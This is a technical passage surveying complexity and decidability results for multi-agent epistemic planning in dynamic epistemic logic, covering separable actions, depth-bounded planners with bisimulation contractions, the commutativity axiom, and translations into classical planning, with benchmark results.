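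Achilleos also uses two kinds of separator to adapt the proof to a single agent who is never wrong and whose links run in both directions. Another version covers a single agent who is never wrong and knows what they know. In this version, the agent at the start of a branch considers every later world on that branch possible, so a symbol would be hard to distinguish from a store placed behind it. Achilleos therefore puts the store before the symbols and adds new blocks between the two.

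For a single agent with negative introspection, planning without postconditions is NP-complete. If the agent's relation is S5, for example, every action either removes some worlds the agent considers possible or has no effect, so a shortest plan has no more steps than the initial state has worlds.

Achilleos suggests that modal depth may be the wrong measure of how hard planning is. The number puzzle is in T(1,−1), an undecidable class, but an algorithm can always decide whether the puzzle has a solution because its announcements can only remove worlds. In the proof for T(1,−1), the strings can become arbitrarily long only because several events can happen in the same world of the store, which copies that world. Separable actions prevent this copying, whatever the depth of their preconditions, because at most one of their events can happen in each world.

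## Limiting the growth of states

Bolander and colleagues trace the hardness of epistemic planning to the combination of growing states and preconditions that test knowledge. Planning in T(0,0) is decidable because actions test only facts. The alternative is to keep the tests of knowledge, however deeply nested, and limit how much the states grow.

If the number of worlds is bounded, a given set of atoms and agents allows only finitely many states, so a search that discards repeated states terminates. Deeply nested preconditions don't prevent this, because an algorithm can evaluate any formula in a given state in polynomial time. The table lists restrictions that limit how much states can grow during a plan.

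| Restriction | What preconditions can test | Can actions change facts? | Does a plan exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separable actions | knowledge of any depth | no | NP-complete |
| Separable actions | knowledge of any depth | yes | PSPACE-complete |
| Plans of at most β actions | knowledge of any depth | yes | PSPACE-complete |
| Chain-shaped actions | facts | no | NP-complete |
| Tree-shaped actions | facts | no | PSPACE-complete |

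### Separable actions

The events of a separable action have mutually inconsistent preconditions, so each old world has at most one successor and the new state has no more worlds than the old one. It also has no more links, because the update links two new worlds only if the old state linked the worlds they come from.

If separable actions also have no postconditions, they can only remove worlds and links. A step that removes nothing leaves the state unchanged, so a shortest plan contains no such step, and its length is at most the number of worlds and links at the start. Carrying out the updates in such a plan and evaluating the goal takes polynomial time, so the planning problem is in NP. Planning is already NP-hard when the only actions are public announcements of facts, so the problem is NP-complete.

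With postconditions, plans can be much longer. Ten worlds and twenty atoms allow 2²⁰⁰ ways of distributing the facts, and a plan might pass through a large share of them. But an algorithm can guess one action at a time, overwrite the old state with the new one and count the steps, using only polynomial memory. By a standard theorem, any problem that can be solved this way is in PSPACE. Classical planning, which doesn't involve knowledge, is a special case and is already PSPACE-complete, so planning with separable actions is PSPACE-complete too.

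### The consecutive numbers puzzle

Every announcement in the number puzzle is a single event, so it is trivially separable. The pair (2,1) denotes the world where Anne has 2 and Bill has 1. With numbers from 0 to 6, the initial state is a chain of six worlds. Bill cannot tell the first world from the second, Anne cannot tell the second from the third, and the two continue to alternate along the chain.

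| Announcement | Remaining worlds |
|---|---|
| none yet | (0,1), (2,1), (2,3), (4,3), (4,5), (6,5) |
| Anne: "I don't know your number" | (2,1), (2,3), (4,3), (4,5) |
| Bill: "I know your number" | (2,1), (4,5) |

If the actual world is (2,1), both announcements are true. No link joins the last two worlds, so Anne and Bill now know each other's numbers.

If the numbers range from 0 to 2, the chain has only the worlds (0,1) and (2,1), and no true announcement removes either. The search therefore finds no new state, so it can return that no plan exists.

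The same thing can happen in a longer chain. Suppose the numbers go up to 6 again, but Anne has 2 and Bill has 3. After Anne's announcement, Bill doesn't know her number either. Saying so removes (2,1) and (4,5) and leaves (2,3) and (4,3), which he cannot tell apart. No further announcement helps. Each informative "I don't know" removes the worlds at both ends of the chain, and the puzzle has a solution unless the actual world is one of the two in the middle. With numbers from 0 to 100, there is a plan for 98 of the 100 possible pairs.

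### What separability excludes

Public actions, semi-private announcements and looking at a coin while others watch are all separable. The standard counterexample is a semi-private assignment, in which someone sets p to true or false and the others see this happen but not which value p gets. Both events can happen in every world, so the number of worlds doubles. If someone sets ten switches behind a screen, one world becomes 1,024, and no two of these can be merged because they differ in which switches are on.

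Private announcements are not separable either, since *skip* can happen wherever the announcement can. Messages that may get lost are also not separable. The restriction therefore rules out the usual models of secrets and unreliable channels, which are among the main reasons for using DEL. Bolander and colleagues mention private communication, which matters for security, as a class that still needs separate study.

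A modeller can sometimes move the uncertainty into the initial state. For the generals' first message, we could add an atom for "the road is safe" and start with both generals uncertain about it. *Delivery* then requires a safe road, and *loss* gets the negation of *delivery*'s precondition, which makes the action separable. But each further trip needs its own atom, so the modeller has to decide in advance how many trips there can be.

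Separability is easy to check but stricter than necessary. It is enough that at most one event can happen in each world that the available plans can reach. This is hard to establish beforehand, so Bolander and colleagues suggest running the same algorithm anyway and stopping if a state grows. Their complexity results also hold if the size of the states stays below some fixed polynomial in the size of the initial state.

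### Plans of limited length

Another way to limit growth is to allow only plans of at most β actions. Bolander and colleagues prove that this problem is PSPACE-complete for unrestricted actions if the input gives β in unary, as a row of β strokes. The input is then at least as long as the plan, so its size accounts for the space needed to write the plan down. In binary, a limit of a million takes only twenty digits, although the plan may have a million steps.

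The proof turns planning into DEL model checking, the task of evaluating a formula with action operators in a given state. The formula ⟨A⟩φ means that some action in the set A is applicable and φ holds after it. We add to A a public action that changes nothing, so that shorter plans count too. A plan of at most β actions for the goal φ then exists exactly when φ, preceded by β copies of ⟨A⟩, is true in the initial state. With β = 3, the formula is ⟨A⟩⟨A⟩⟨A⟩φ.

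Guillaume Aucher and François Schwarzentruber proved in 2013 that polynomial memory is enough for such model checking, even though thirty actions with two events each can turn one world into more than a billion. An algorithm does not have to store all these worlds at once, because it can identify each one by its history, an initial world and thirty events, and work out the facts and links from the histories as needed.

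Aucher and Schwarzentruber also showed that model checking is PSPACE-hard, but their proof used an operator for choosing between actions. Bolander, Jensen and Schwarzentruber proved hardness for checking a given plan without using this operator. Finding a plan of limited length is therefore in the same complexity class as checking one. However, a negative answer rules out only plans up to the limit, and no algorithm can compute a limit that is high enough for every task.

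### Chains and trees

Bolander, Jensen and Schwarzentruber also studied how the shape of event models affects the growth of states when preconditions are only about facts and there are no postconditions. Repeating a chain-shaped action has no effect, so a plan needs each such action at most once.

States hardly grow under chain-shaped actions. Each link we follow from the actual world moves every action's chain one event forward, until that chain reaches its last event, so the number of links we follow determines the event in every chain. If the initial state has four worlds and no chain has more than five events, at most 4 × 5 = 20 worlds are reachable after any plan. A computer can thus check a plan in polynomial time, and the problem is in NP.

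In a tree-shaped action, an event can link to several others, but branches never rejoin. A plan never needs to use such an action more times than its tree has leaves, so plans need only be polynomially long. States can still grow exponentially, because n actions can produce a state with 2ⁿ branches. Planning with tree-shaped actions is PSPACE-complete.

For a goal of a given depth, a tree can replace any event model of this factual kind. For example, the event model of a private announcement has three paths of length 2, so the tree for a goal of depth 2 has three leaves. But if every event links to three others, the tree for a goal of depth 10 has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 leaves, so the replacement is practical only for shallow goals or simple models.

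### When knowledge commutes

Restrictions on states offer another approach. Burigana, Felli and colleagues (2023), in *A Semantic Approach to Decidability in Epistemic Planning (Extended Version)*, add the commutativity axiom to S5:

K_i K_j φ → K_j K_i φ, for any two agents i and j.

One axiom requires that if Anne knows that Bill knows φ, then Bill knows that Anne knows φ. In terms of links, any world we can reach by a link for Anne and then one for Bill must also be reachable by a link for Bill and then one for Anne. The product update does not always preserve this property, so Burigana and colleagues accept a plan only if every state it visits satisfies the axiom.

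They argue that the axiom suits cooperative tasks, in which agents communicate or monitor each other and act so that others can observe the effects. They consider it less suitable for loosely organised groups.

The generals' first message already violates it. After a successful delivery, general b knows that general a knows d (the attack is at dawn), but a does not know that b knows d. The only action applicable at the start therefore leads to a forbidden state. If the goal is common knowledge of the attack, the search stops at once and correctly reports that there is no plan, whereas ordinary breadth-first search would run forever. But the search also wrongly reports that there is no plan for "b knows d", which takes one message in plain S5, or for "a knows that b knows d", which takes two.

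Even without an unreliable messenger, a public announcement can break the axiom. In the earlier example where someone announces "p or q", Anne learns p and knows that Bill knows it too, but Bill doesn't know that she knows it. The planner therefore has to reject the announcement, even though everyone observed everything that happened. The case for cooperative settings is weaker than it looks, because agents who observe the same action can draw different conclusions from it.

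The axiom does give a finite definition of common knowledge. Since it holds for every pair of agents, we can reorder knowledge operators freely, and in S5 two adjacent operators for the same agent are equivalent to one. With two agents, K_a K_b K_a K_b φ becomes K_a K_a K_b K_b φ and then K_a K_b φ. Longer sequences reduce in the same way, so φ is common knowledge if a knows that b knows it. With n agents, a sequence of n operators, one for each agent, is enough.

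### Why the axiom does not limit growth

Burigana and colleagues conclude from this that planning under the axiom is decidable. With two agents, every reachable world is at most two links away. They infer that formulas of depth 3 can distinguish any two worlds that differ. A finite set of atoms yields only finitely many non-equivalent formulas of depth 3, which would limit the size of contracted states.

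The inference fails because evaluating a formula can involve moving back and forth between nearby worlds any number of times. Suppose Anne and Bill each draw a number from 1 to k and look only at their own. The only atom, p, means that Anne's number is no higher than Bill's. This situation satisfies the axiom, since each agent's links change only the other's number and the order of the changes makes no difference.

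No two of the k² worlds satisfy the same set of formulas. Anne knows p exactly when she has 1. Bill knows "if p is true, Anne knows p" exactly when he has 1. Anne knows "if p is false, Bill has 1" exactly when she has 1 or 2. We can continue this way to get a formula for each number, although higher numbers need deeper formulas. With a hundred numbers there are 10,000 worlds, and contraction cannot merge any of them.

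Logicians have known the general fact behind this example since 1971. A logic is locally tabular if any finite set of atoms allows only finitely many non-equivalent formulas. S5 for one agent has this property. *Locally tabular products of modal logics* (Shapirovsky and Sliusarev, 2024) cites the combination of two independent S5 relations, which the number example uses, as the simplest case where the property is lost.

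The theorem itself is also false, because such a grid of worlds can serve as a Turing machine's tape. The cells are the worlds where Anne and Bill have equal numbers, marked with an atom *cell*. A second atom, *step*, marks the worlds where Anne's number is one higher than Bill's. From the cell (2,2), a link for Bill leads to the *step* world (3,2), and a link for Anne leads from there to the next cell, (3,3). The same links lead back in reverse order. A postcondition of depth 2 can therefore refer to the neighbouring cells and set a cell's new contents accordingly.

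The tape also has to grow, so we use an action with four events: nobody's number changes, Anne's rises by one, Bill's rises by one, or both rise. A number can rise only if it is the highest, k. Bill has the highest number exactly when he knows that *step* is false, and Anne has it exactly when she knows "if this is a *cell* world, Bill has the highest number". Each notices only whether their own number rises. The first event can happen in every world, so the update keeps all the old worlds and adds every combination with the new number k + 1. The result is again a complete grid, which satisfies the axiom.

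With suitable postconditions, this one action can carry out a step of the machine and add a blank cell. The goal is that Anne considers it possible that Bill considers it possible that the machine has halted, which covers the whole grid. A plan exists exactly when the machine halts, so planning with two agents is undecidable even if every state satisfies the commutativity axiom. This construction changes facts, so it does not show whether planning is also undecidable with purely epistemic actions.

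### Weaker versions of the axiom

Burigana and colleagues also consider two weaker axioms. The first requires the order to be reversible only after k repetitions, so that (K_i K_j)ᵏ φ implies (K_j K_i)ᵏ φ. The original axiom is the case k = 1. The generals can exchange 2(k − 1) messages before they violate the weaker axiom. With k = 2, they can exchange two messages and achieve "a knows that b knows d", but their nested knowledge is still limited, though at a greater depth.

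Burigana and colleagues prove that planning is undecidable for three or more agents when k is at least 2. They adapt Aucher and Bolander's chains of blocks, using a third agent so that no long path alternates between the same two agents. They state that planning for two agents is decidable for every k.

The second axiom lets us reorder a sequence of knowledge operators only if it contains ℓ operators, all for different agents. With ℓ = 3, for example, "Anne knows that Bill knows that Carol knows φ" implies the same statement with the three names in any other order. Burigana and colleagues state that planning is decidable for every ℓ up to the number of agents.

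Both decidability claims rely on the same faulty limit on the number of worlds. The Turing machine construction refutes them too, because every state that satisfies the original axiom also satisfies the weaker ones. If a task needs more than two agents, we can add agents who can tell all worlds and events apart. The undecidability result for three or more agents does not depend on the limit and still holds.

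Burigana and colleagues mainly apply their theorem to argue that planning is decidable for the knowledge fragment of mA*, whose decidability they describe as an open problem. This conclusion also holds, but for a different reason. The fragment leaves out agents who are unaware of an action. It contains public changes of fact, which have a single event, and sensing and announcements that everyone notices, which have two events, one requiring a formula and the other its negation. All these actions are separable, so planning in the fragment is decidable with polynomial memory, whether or not knowledge commutes. The same argument covers Kominis and Geffner's planner, whose actions are also separable.

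## Limiting how deeply the planner reasons

Separable actions keep states small, but they exclude private messages and unreliable channels. Another approach allows every kind of action and has the planner ignore whatever lies too deep in a state to matter. Four depths are easy to confuse here. Suppose ten messages have got through and the generals' goal is only that b knows of the attack, d.

- **Depth of the goal.** "b knows d" has modal depth 1.
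- **Depth of the action conditions.** Delivery and loss depend only on facts, so their conditions have depth 0. The classes T(m,n) limit this depth.
- **Depth of the knowledge in the state.** After ten messages, the formula about d with ten alternating knowledge operators is true, and the one with eleven is false.
- **Depth of the planner's reasoning.** To find the one-message plan, the planner only has to evaluate formulas of depth 1, however much more the states contain.

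In *Depth-Bounded Epistemic Planning*, first posted in 2024, Bolander and colleagues limit only the planner's reasoning.

### Counting states up to a given depth

Two worlds are 0-bisimilar if they have the same true atoms. They are (b+1)-bisimilar if, in addition, every world an agent considers possible from either one has a b-bisimilar partner that the same agent considers possible from the other. Two states are b-bisimilar if their designated worlds are, and this holds exactly when the states satisfy the same formulas up to modal depth b. For example, the messenger is with general a after both the second and the fourth message, and these two states are 2-bisimilar. They differ at depth 3, because "general b knows that general a knows that general b knows d" is true only after the fourth message.

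To count the states that differ up to a given depth, we can describe worlds in layers. At depth 0, a description lists the true atoms. At depth k+1, it lists the true atoms and, for each agent, the set of depth-k descriptions of the worlds that the agent considers possible. If Nₖ is the number of descriptions of depth k, then:

- N₀ = 2^atoms
- Nₖ₊₁ = 2^atoms × 2^(agents × Nₖ)

With one atom and two agents, N₀ is 2, N₁ is 2 × 2⁴ = 32, and N₂ is 2 × 2⁶⁴, or about 3.7 × 10¹⁹.

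These numbers include states in which agents have false beliefs or consider nothing possible. S5 excludes such states, so its numbers are much smaller. Up to depth k+1, an S5 agent's view is a set of pairs, each consisting of a truth value for the atom and a view that the other agent might have up to depth k. The set must contain the actual pair and may contain any of the others. If Mₖ is the number of views that fit a given actual situation, then M₀ = 1, Mₖ₊₁ = 2^(2Mₖ − 1), and the number of states is 2 × Mₖ².

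| Depth | States without conditions on the relations | States in S5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 32 | 8 |
| 2 | about 3.7 × 10¹⁹ | 128 |
| 3 | a number with about 2.2 × 10¹⁹ digits | about 2.1 billion |
| 4 | | a number with 39,457 digits |

Each depth of reasoning allows only finitely many states, but exhaustive search is infeasible from depth 4 on, even with a single fact and two agents who are never wrong.

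### Cutting a state down to a given depth

A planner that reasons only up to depth b can replace each state with a smallest b-bisimilar one. Earlier work on epistemic planning merged b-bisimilar worlds, just as ordinary contraction merges bisimilar ones. *Better Bounded Bisimulation Contractions* (Bolander and Burigana, 2024) shows that the resulting state can be far larger than necessary.

In a chain of four worlds, v0 to v3, with one agent, each world links only to the next, and v3 has no links. Suppose p is true everywhere, v0 is designated, and b is 3. A formula of depth 3 can follow at most three links from v0, and p is true at every world along the way. A single world with a loop and p true therefore satisfies the same formulas up to depth 3 as v0. But merging 3-bisimilar worlds leaves the chain unchanged, because no two of its worlds are 3-bisimilar. v3 is the only world where the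 agent considers nothing possible, v2 is the only world one link away from v3, and v1 is the only world two links away. Formulas of depth 1, 2 and 3, respectively, express these differences.

Merging requires more agreement than the planner needs. If the designated world has to be right up to depth b, a world d links away only has to be right up to depth b − d, its remaining depth. Bolander and Burigana's rooted contraction uses this. If world x is at least as close to the designated world as y, and the two agree up to y's remaining depth, x can represent y, so the contraction deletes y and redirects its incoming links to x. In the chain, v1 has a remaining depth of 2, and v0 agrees with it up to depth 2. Redirecting the link from v0 to v1 turns it into a loop at v0 and makes the other three worlds unreachable.

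Merging v0 with v1 would not have worked, because the merged world would also have had v1's link to v2. The end of the chain would then have been two links away instead of three, and a formula of depth 3 can distinguish these two cases.

The generals' state after ten messages has twelve worlds, and ordinary contraction cannot remove any of them. With the depth bound b = 2, merging 2-bisimilar worlds leaves seven, because the three worlds at each end of the chain still differ from the ones in the middle. The rooted contraction has only two worlds: the actual world and one where d is true and the messenger is gone. Only general a can tell them apart. In this smaller state d is common knowledge, although it is not in the original, but this difference doesn't matter if the planner evaluates only formulas up to depth 2.

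Bolander and Burigana prove that no b-bisimilar state has fewer worlds than the rooted contraction, and that a refined version also has as few links as possible. The saving over merging can be exponential. Their example is a binary tree with b levels below the designated root and a separate atom for each level. Every leaf has extra links to a different selection of worlds on the leftmost branch. Only these links distinguish worlds on the same level, and they are one step too deep for a formula of depth b evaluated at the root to detect. With b = 10, merging keeps all 2,047 worlds, while the rooted contraction keeps 11, one for each level.

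A search also has to recognise states it has already visited. When several worlds can represent the same deleted world, the rooted contraction chooses among them by an arbitrary ordering, so two b-bisimilar states can end up with different links. The canonical contraction of Bolander and colleagues names each world by its layered description and chooses by a fixed order on these descriptions. Two b-bisimilar states then have identical contractions, so the planner can compare them directly.

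### How much depth an action uses up

If two states are b-bisimilar and we apply the same action to both, the resulting states are (b − c)-bisimilar, provided the action's preconditions and postconditions have depth at most c. Bolander credits this theorem to joint work with Lequen. The guarantee drops by c because the reduction axioms can turn a formula of depth k about the new state into one of depth k + c about the old state, with preconditions and postconditions of depth c beneath all k knowledge operators.

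The number puzzle shows what goes wrong if the planner ignores this loss. In the earlier plan for numbers up to 6, Anne holds 2 and Bill holds 1. The first announcement is that Anne doesn't know Bill's number, and the second is that Bill now knows hers. The goal and both announcements have depth 1.

With a bound of 2, the contracted initial state contains the actual world (2,1) and the worlds (0,1), (2,3) and (4,3). Since (4,3) is two links from the actual world, its remaining depth is 0 and the contraction drops its outgoing links. In the model, Anne then considers nothing possible in (4,3) and so "knows" Bill's number there. Her announcement wrongly removes this world, so Bill seems to know Anne's number in (2,3), and his announcement wrongly leaves (2,3) in place. Anne still considers (2,3) possible, and the plan appears to fail. With a bound of 3, the planner gets the right result.

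If a plan has ℓ actions with conditions of depth at most c, and the goal has depth g, a bound of cℓ + g is always high enough. For the number puzzle this gives 1 × 2 + 1 = 3. A plan with five actions with depth-1 conditions and a depth-2 goal needs at most 7, because each action uses up one level and two must remain for the goal. Actions with purely factual conditions use up no levels.

A smaller bound may also be enough. If the contraction is fully bisimilar to the original state, it has lost no information, and the next action uses up no depth.

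### Searching with a rising bound

Bolander and colleagues' algorithm combines contraction with breadth-first search:

1. Set the bound b to the depth of the goal.
2. Replace the initial state with its canonical b-contraction and record b as its remaining depth.
3. Take the next state in the queue. If the goal is true there, return the plan that led to it.
4. Otherwise, apply each applicable action that leaves enough depth to evaluate the goal. Contract the result to the new remaining depth and add it to the queue, unless the search has already visited it.
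5. If the queue is empty, increase b by one and start again.

The planner marks contracted states that are fully bisimilar to the originals. For these states, it need not reduce the remaining depth after the next action, and it can keep them when it increases the bound.

The algorithm is sound, meaning that every plan it returns works under the ordinary, unbounded definition, because each contracted state is accurate at least up to the depth of the goal. It is also complete in that it finds a plan whenever one exists, since the rising bound eventually reaches cℓ + g for some plan. If the task is unsolvable, the algorithm may keep raising the bound forever, because an empty queue generally means only that no plan works within the current bound.

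If all action conditions are factual, however, a single round with the bound set to the goal's depth is enough to decide whether a plan exists. Suppose the generals' goal is for general b to know that there will be no attack, which is impossible because d is true. With a bound of 1, the state after the third message has the same contraction as the state after the first, so the search runs out of new states and can report that no plan exists. With ordinary contraction, it would run forever. The bounded search thus gives a second proof that planning in T(0,0) is decidable, with the same upper bound on running time as the automata.

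For any fixed bound b, a round visits at most N_b states, a tower of b + 1 exponentials, so it runs in (b+1)-fold exponential time. In the abstract of their 2024 version, Bolander and colleagues called the algorithm complete for this complexity class, but the proof establishes only the upper bound. In their 2025 revision, they write only that the algorithm runs within this class.

The first plan found requires the least depth of reasoning, but it may not be the shortest. For example, a robot might open every box itself when a single announcement would have been enough, because the announcement's precondition concerns what someone knows. The bound applies only to the planner. The agents in the model still reason without limit, so the method does not describe people who lose track of what others know about them.

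In *Decidable Multi-agent Epistemic Planning*, Feng and Lakemeyer (2026) instead limit the agents themselves, letting them reason about one another's descriptions of the available actions only up to a fixed depth. They work in the situation calculus, another logic for reasoning about actions. Their method reduces questions about future states to questions about the initial state. In DEL, this reduction can add c levels of nesting for every action, but theirs stays within the fixed depth, which makes planning decidable. Their algorithm also finds a shortest plan.

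### Is nesting the only difficulty?

Even when a problem is decidable, the time needed to solve it can grow exponentially with the size of the task. Parameterised complexity is the study of which features of a task cause this growth. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable for certain parameters if an algorithm can solve it in time f × q, where f depends only on the parameters and can grow arbitrarily fast, and q is a polynomial in the size of the input.

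Bolander and colleagues show that epistemic planning is fixed-parameter tractable if the parameters are all of the following:

- the number of agents
- the number of atoms
- the depth of the action conditions
- the depth of the goal
- the maximum length of the plan

If these five numbers stay small, the running time grows only polynomially with the size of the initial state, the event models and the set of actions. But f is again a tower of exponentials. With one atom, two agents and a reasoning depth of 2, the general upper limit on the number of states is already 3.7 × 10¹⁹. "Tractable" here therefore describes only how the running time grows, and the planner may still be slow.

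Van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik used these parameters in 2018 to study theory of mind, the ability to attribute knowledge and beliefs to others. They analysed the problem of checking whether a given plan works. Bolander and Lequen later showed that this problem is not fixed-parameter tractable if any of the five parameters is left out. It is therefore not enough to limit only the depth of nesting, or to limit everything except the depth of the goal.

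Checking a goal can be hard even at depth 1. When someone sets n switches behind a screen, the goal that an onlooker knows φ, a formula about the switches, holds only if φ is true for all 2ⁿ settings. An algorithm that could always check this in polynomial time could also solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. The difficulty comes from the number of facts and actions, since the goal doesn't involve knowledge about anyone else's knowledge.

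### Tests of the bounded planner

For the 2024 version, Bolander and colleagues compared their bounded planner with a breadth-first search that uses ordinary contractions, on standard benchmarks about looking at a coin in a box and sharing information. The bounded planner was consistently faster, although in most cases the two searches computed a similar number of states. Bolander and colleagues therefore attribute the speedup mainly to the smaller size of the contracted states.

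They also designed a task called Switches to show the method at its best. One agent has to turn on n switches, each supervised by a different agent. Only the supervisor sees the switch turned on, and all the others believe nothing has happened. Agents can also tell each other which switches are on. The goal is for all the switches to be on, whatever anyone believes about them.

Both the goal and the switching actions have depth 0, so the bounded planner starts with b = 0. It ignores the communication actions, whose preconditions concern knowledge, and reduces every state to a single world. In the ordinary search, each switch makes the state deeper because it adds another false belief.

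| Switches | Bounded planner | Breadth-first search with ordinary contraction |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 seconds | 5 minutes |
| 9 | 3 minutes | no plan after 30 minutes |

The bounded planner still took about eleven times as long for nine switches as for eight, even though each state had only one world. This is probably because this version used a tree search, which does not detect repeated states. Eight switches can be turned on in 40,320 different orders and nine in 362,880, but nine switches have only 512 on/off combinations. A search that detected repeated states would need to visit at most 512 states.

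For the version published in 2025, Bolander and colleagues built a new planner, DAEDALUS, and compared it with EFP 2.0, an established planner that also searches through epistemic states. Their co-author Alessandro Burigana presented results on nine kinds of task at a conference tutorial that November, including the number puzzle and a version of the muddy children puzzle. The comparison with EFP 2.0 covers six of the nine.

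| Method compared with the bounded search | Timeouts of that method | Timeouts of the bounded search |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search with ordinary contraction | 104 | 44 |
| Bounded search without special treatment of fully bisimilar states | 52 | 44 |
| Bounded search with rooted instead of canonical contractions | 170 | 44 |
| EFP 2.0 | 125 | 31 |

The version with rooted contractions timed out more often than ordinary breadth-first search, although rooted contractions are just as small as canonical ones. Much of the planner's advantage therefore depends on recognising repeated states quickly, not only on keeping states small. The comparison with EFP 2.0 is harder to interpret because the two programs differ in more than their treatment of depth.

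## Translating nested belief into classical planning

DAEDALUS can ignore everything below a certain depth, but it still has to build, contract and compare epistemic states. A classical state is only a set of true atoms, and researchers have spent decades speeding up planners for such states. Several groups have therefore tried to encode agents' beliefs as a finite list of ordinary atoms, so that an existing classical planner can do the search. *Dynamic Term-Modal Logics for First-Order Epistemic Planning* calls this the compilation approach. The range of beliefs the planner can reason about then depends on which atoms are in the list.

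### Belief statements as atoms

*Planning Over Multi-Agent Epistemic States* (Muise, Belle and colleagues, 2015) uses belief literals, which are statements such as "Anne believes that Bill considers p possible". Let B_a mean "a believes" and P_a mean "a considers it possible". A belief literal is a possibly empty sequence of these operators followed by an atom or its negation, such as ¬p, B_a p or B_a P_b ¬p. Belief literals contain no "and" or "or", and the modeller limits their nesting to a maximum depth d. The state contains the literals that the planning agent believes.

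Each place in the sequence has two possible operators per agent, so the number of literals up to depth d is 2 × atoms × the sum of (2 × agents)ᵏ for k from 0 to d. With five atoms, three agents and a depth of 3, there are 10 × (1 + 6 + 36 + 216) = 2,590 literals.

Up to a constant, the formula matches the sizes that Muise, Belle and colleagues (2021) report in the extended paper *Efficient Multi-agent Epistemic Planning*. In their Corridor task, agents walk along a row of rooms and pass on a single secret. With three agents and depth 3, the formula gives 518 literals, and the translated task has 558 atoms. The difference is 40 for every number of agents and every depth they tried. These 40 atoms are presumably "always known" facts, such as the layout of the rooms, which need only one atom each because their truth value is common knowledge throughout.

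The total of 2,590 includes redundant literals. In KD45, B_a B_a p means the same as B_a p. Leaving out all literals in which two neighbouring operators belong to the same agent would reduce the total to 1,270.

### Effects that keep beliefs consistent

To a classical planner, B_b p and B_b ¬p are two unrelated atoms, so nothing prevents a state from containing both. Muise and colleagues solve this by adding effects to the actions before the search begins. Suppose the modeller writes that an action makes Bill believe p. The translation turns this into four effects:

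- add B_b p;
- remove P_b ¬p, which contradicts it;
- add P_b p, which follows from it because beliefs are consistent;
- remove B_b ¬p, which contradicts P_b p.

Similarly, an action that removes a literal also removes every literal that implies it. If Bill no longer considers p possible, he can't go on believing p.

Another rule covers effects that may or may not happen. Suppose pressing a switch turns on a lamp if the switch works. The planning agent believes the lamp is off and doesn't know whether the switch works. After pressing it, the agent must stop believing that the lamp is off, but doesn't come to believe that it is on.

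The last group of effects concerns observers. For each action, the modeller gives a condition under which an agent notices it, such as being in the same room. If Anne turns on the light and Bill is there, the translation adds "Bill believes that the light is on". If Carol is there too, it adds "Carol believes that Bill believes that the light is on", and so on up to depth d. An agent who is elsewhere keeps their old beliefs, which may now be false.

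These beliefs are also easy to correct. In the translated task, announcing that the parcel has arrived replaces the daughter's false belief with a true one. Under the product update, the same announcement would leave her considering no world possible.

Muise and colleagues prove that the translated task has the same plans as the original, provided belief literals up to depth d can describe the original task. For a fixed depth, the translation is only polynomially larger than the original, so finding a plan without branches takes polynomial memory, as in classical planning. The 2021 version also allows actions with several outcomes that the planning agent observes, such as asking a yes/no question, and passes these tasks to planners that produce branching plans.

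### Losing "p or q"

In the errand with two post offices, let p mean that the parcel is at the first office and q that it is at the second. The parent knows that p or q is true, but not which. In DEL, once the parent learns that p is false, the parent knows q.

Belief literals can express only that the parent considers p, ¬p, q and ¬q possible. The same four literals describe a parent who thinks the parcel may have got lost in the post. When the parent learns that p is false, the added effects change the literals about p but not the ones about q, so if the goal is for the parent to believe q, the planner adds an unnecessary trip to the second office.

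If the goal is secrecy, the planner can return a plan that fails. Suppose the daughter knows that her present is in either the wardrobe or the car, and she must not find out that it is in the wardrobe. Telling her that it isn't in the car reveals the secret. But in the translated state she still considers it possible that the present isn't in the wardrobe, so the planner accepts this announcement. The correctness proof doesn't cover this case, because belief literals can't describe what she knows at the start.

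The restriction also makes the translation work. If a consistent set of belief literals implies another belief literal, then some single member of the set implies it alone, so the added effects can deal with one literal at a time. This fails with disjunction, because "Bill believes p or q" and "Bill believes ¬p" together imply that Bill believes q, although neither does so alone. A modeller can add a single atom for "p or q", but must write by hand the effects that connect it with p and q.

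Nested beliefs introduce disjunctions even when the facts contain none. In an example by Muise and colleagues, an envelope contains a true secret s, and Alice and Bob can each look inside while the other watches. The goal is for Bob to believe that Alice believes s. If Bob looks first, he believes s, and when Alice looks, he believes that she believes it too. If Alice looks first, Bob should remember that she believes either s or ¬s, but no belief literal can express this, so when he then looks, he doesn't conclude that she believes s. In DEL, both orders lead to the same state.

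### How far the translation scales

For Corridor, Muise and colleagues measured the time for the translation and for the search separately.

| Agents | Depth | Atoms | Translation | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 54 | 0.1 seconds | 0.03 seconds |
| 3 | 3 | 558 | 0.8 seconds | 0.04 seconds |
| 3 | 5 | 18,702 | 56 seconds | 3 seconds |
| 5 | 5 | 222,262 | 30 minutes | out of memory |
| 7 | 5 | | out of memory | |

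Depth is the main obstacle. Muise and colleagues reply that most of the interesting uses they have found need only depth 1 or 2.

In a harder task, Grapevine, each agent has a secret, and agents move between three rooms and share secrets or lie about them. The goals can include misconceptions, for example that agent a believes agent b's secret while b believes that a doesn't. On one task with four agents and depth 2, a newer version of the classical planner reduced the search time from 216 to 2.4 seconds. This supports one of the main arguments for translation, that it benefits from progress in classical planning without further work.

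Muise and colleagues also ran six Grapevine tasks on EFP 2.0, which searches through epistemic states. EFP 2.0 took 45 minutes on a task that their own translation-based planner solved in half a second, and it failed to solve two others within an hour. But much of the gap came from facts irrelevant to the goal. With these removed by hand, EFP 2.0 solved the 45-minute task in 100 seconds and one of the depth-2 tasks in 0.9 seconds, compared with 9.3 seconds for the translation-based planner.

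Huang, Fang and colleagues (2018) object in *A General Multi-agent Epistemic Planner Based on Higher-order Belief Change* that planners based on translation produce only linear plans, are restricted to public actions and cannot handle disjunctive beliefs. Muise and colleagues' current version removes the first two limits but not the third. Huang and colleagues' planner, MEPK, accepts arbitrary formulas and rewrites them into a normal form that makes reasoning faster. On the smallest Grapevine task, MEPK ran out of memory, while Muise and colleagues' translation took less than a second. Muise and colleagues themselves call this comparison unfair, because they had to write the added effects into MEPK's input, which grew from under 100 lines to more than 12,000.

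### Keeping the initial worlds

In *Beliefs in Multiagent Planning*, Kominis and Geffner (2015) also use classical planners but keep disjunction. They assume that all agents start with the same set of possible worlds, that physical actions are deterministic, and that everyone notices every action. The result of sensing may be private, but the other agents know that the sensing took place. All these actions are separable, so no world splits in two, and the planner can label each world by the initial world it came from.

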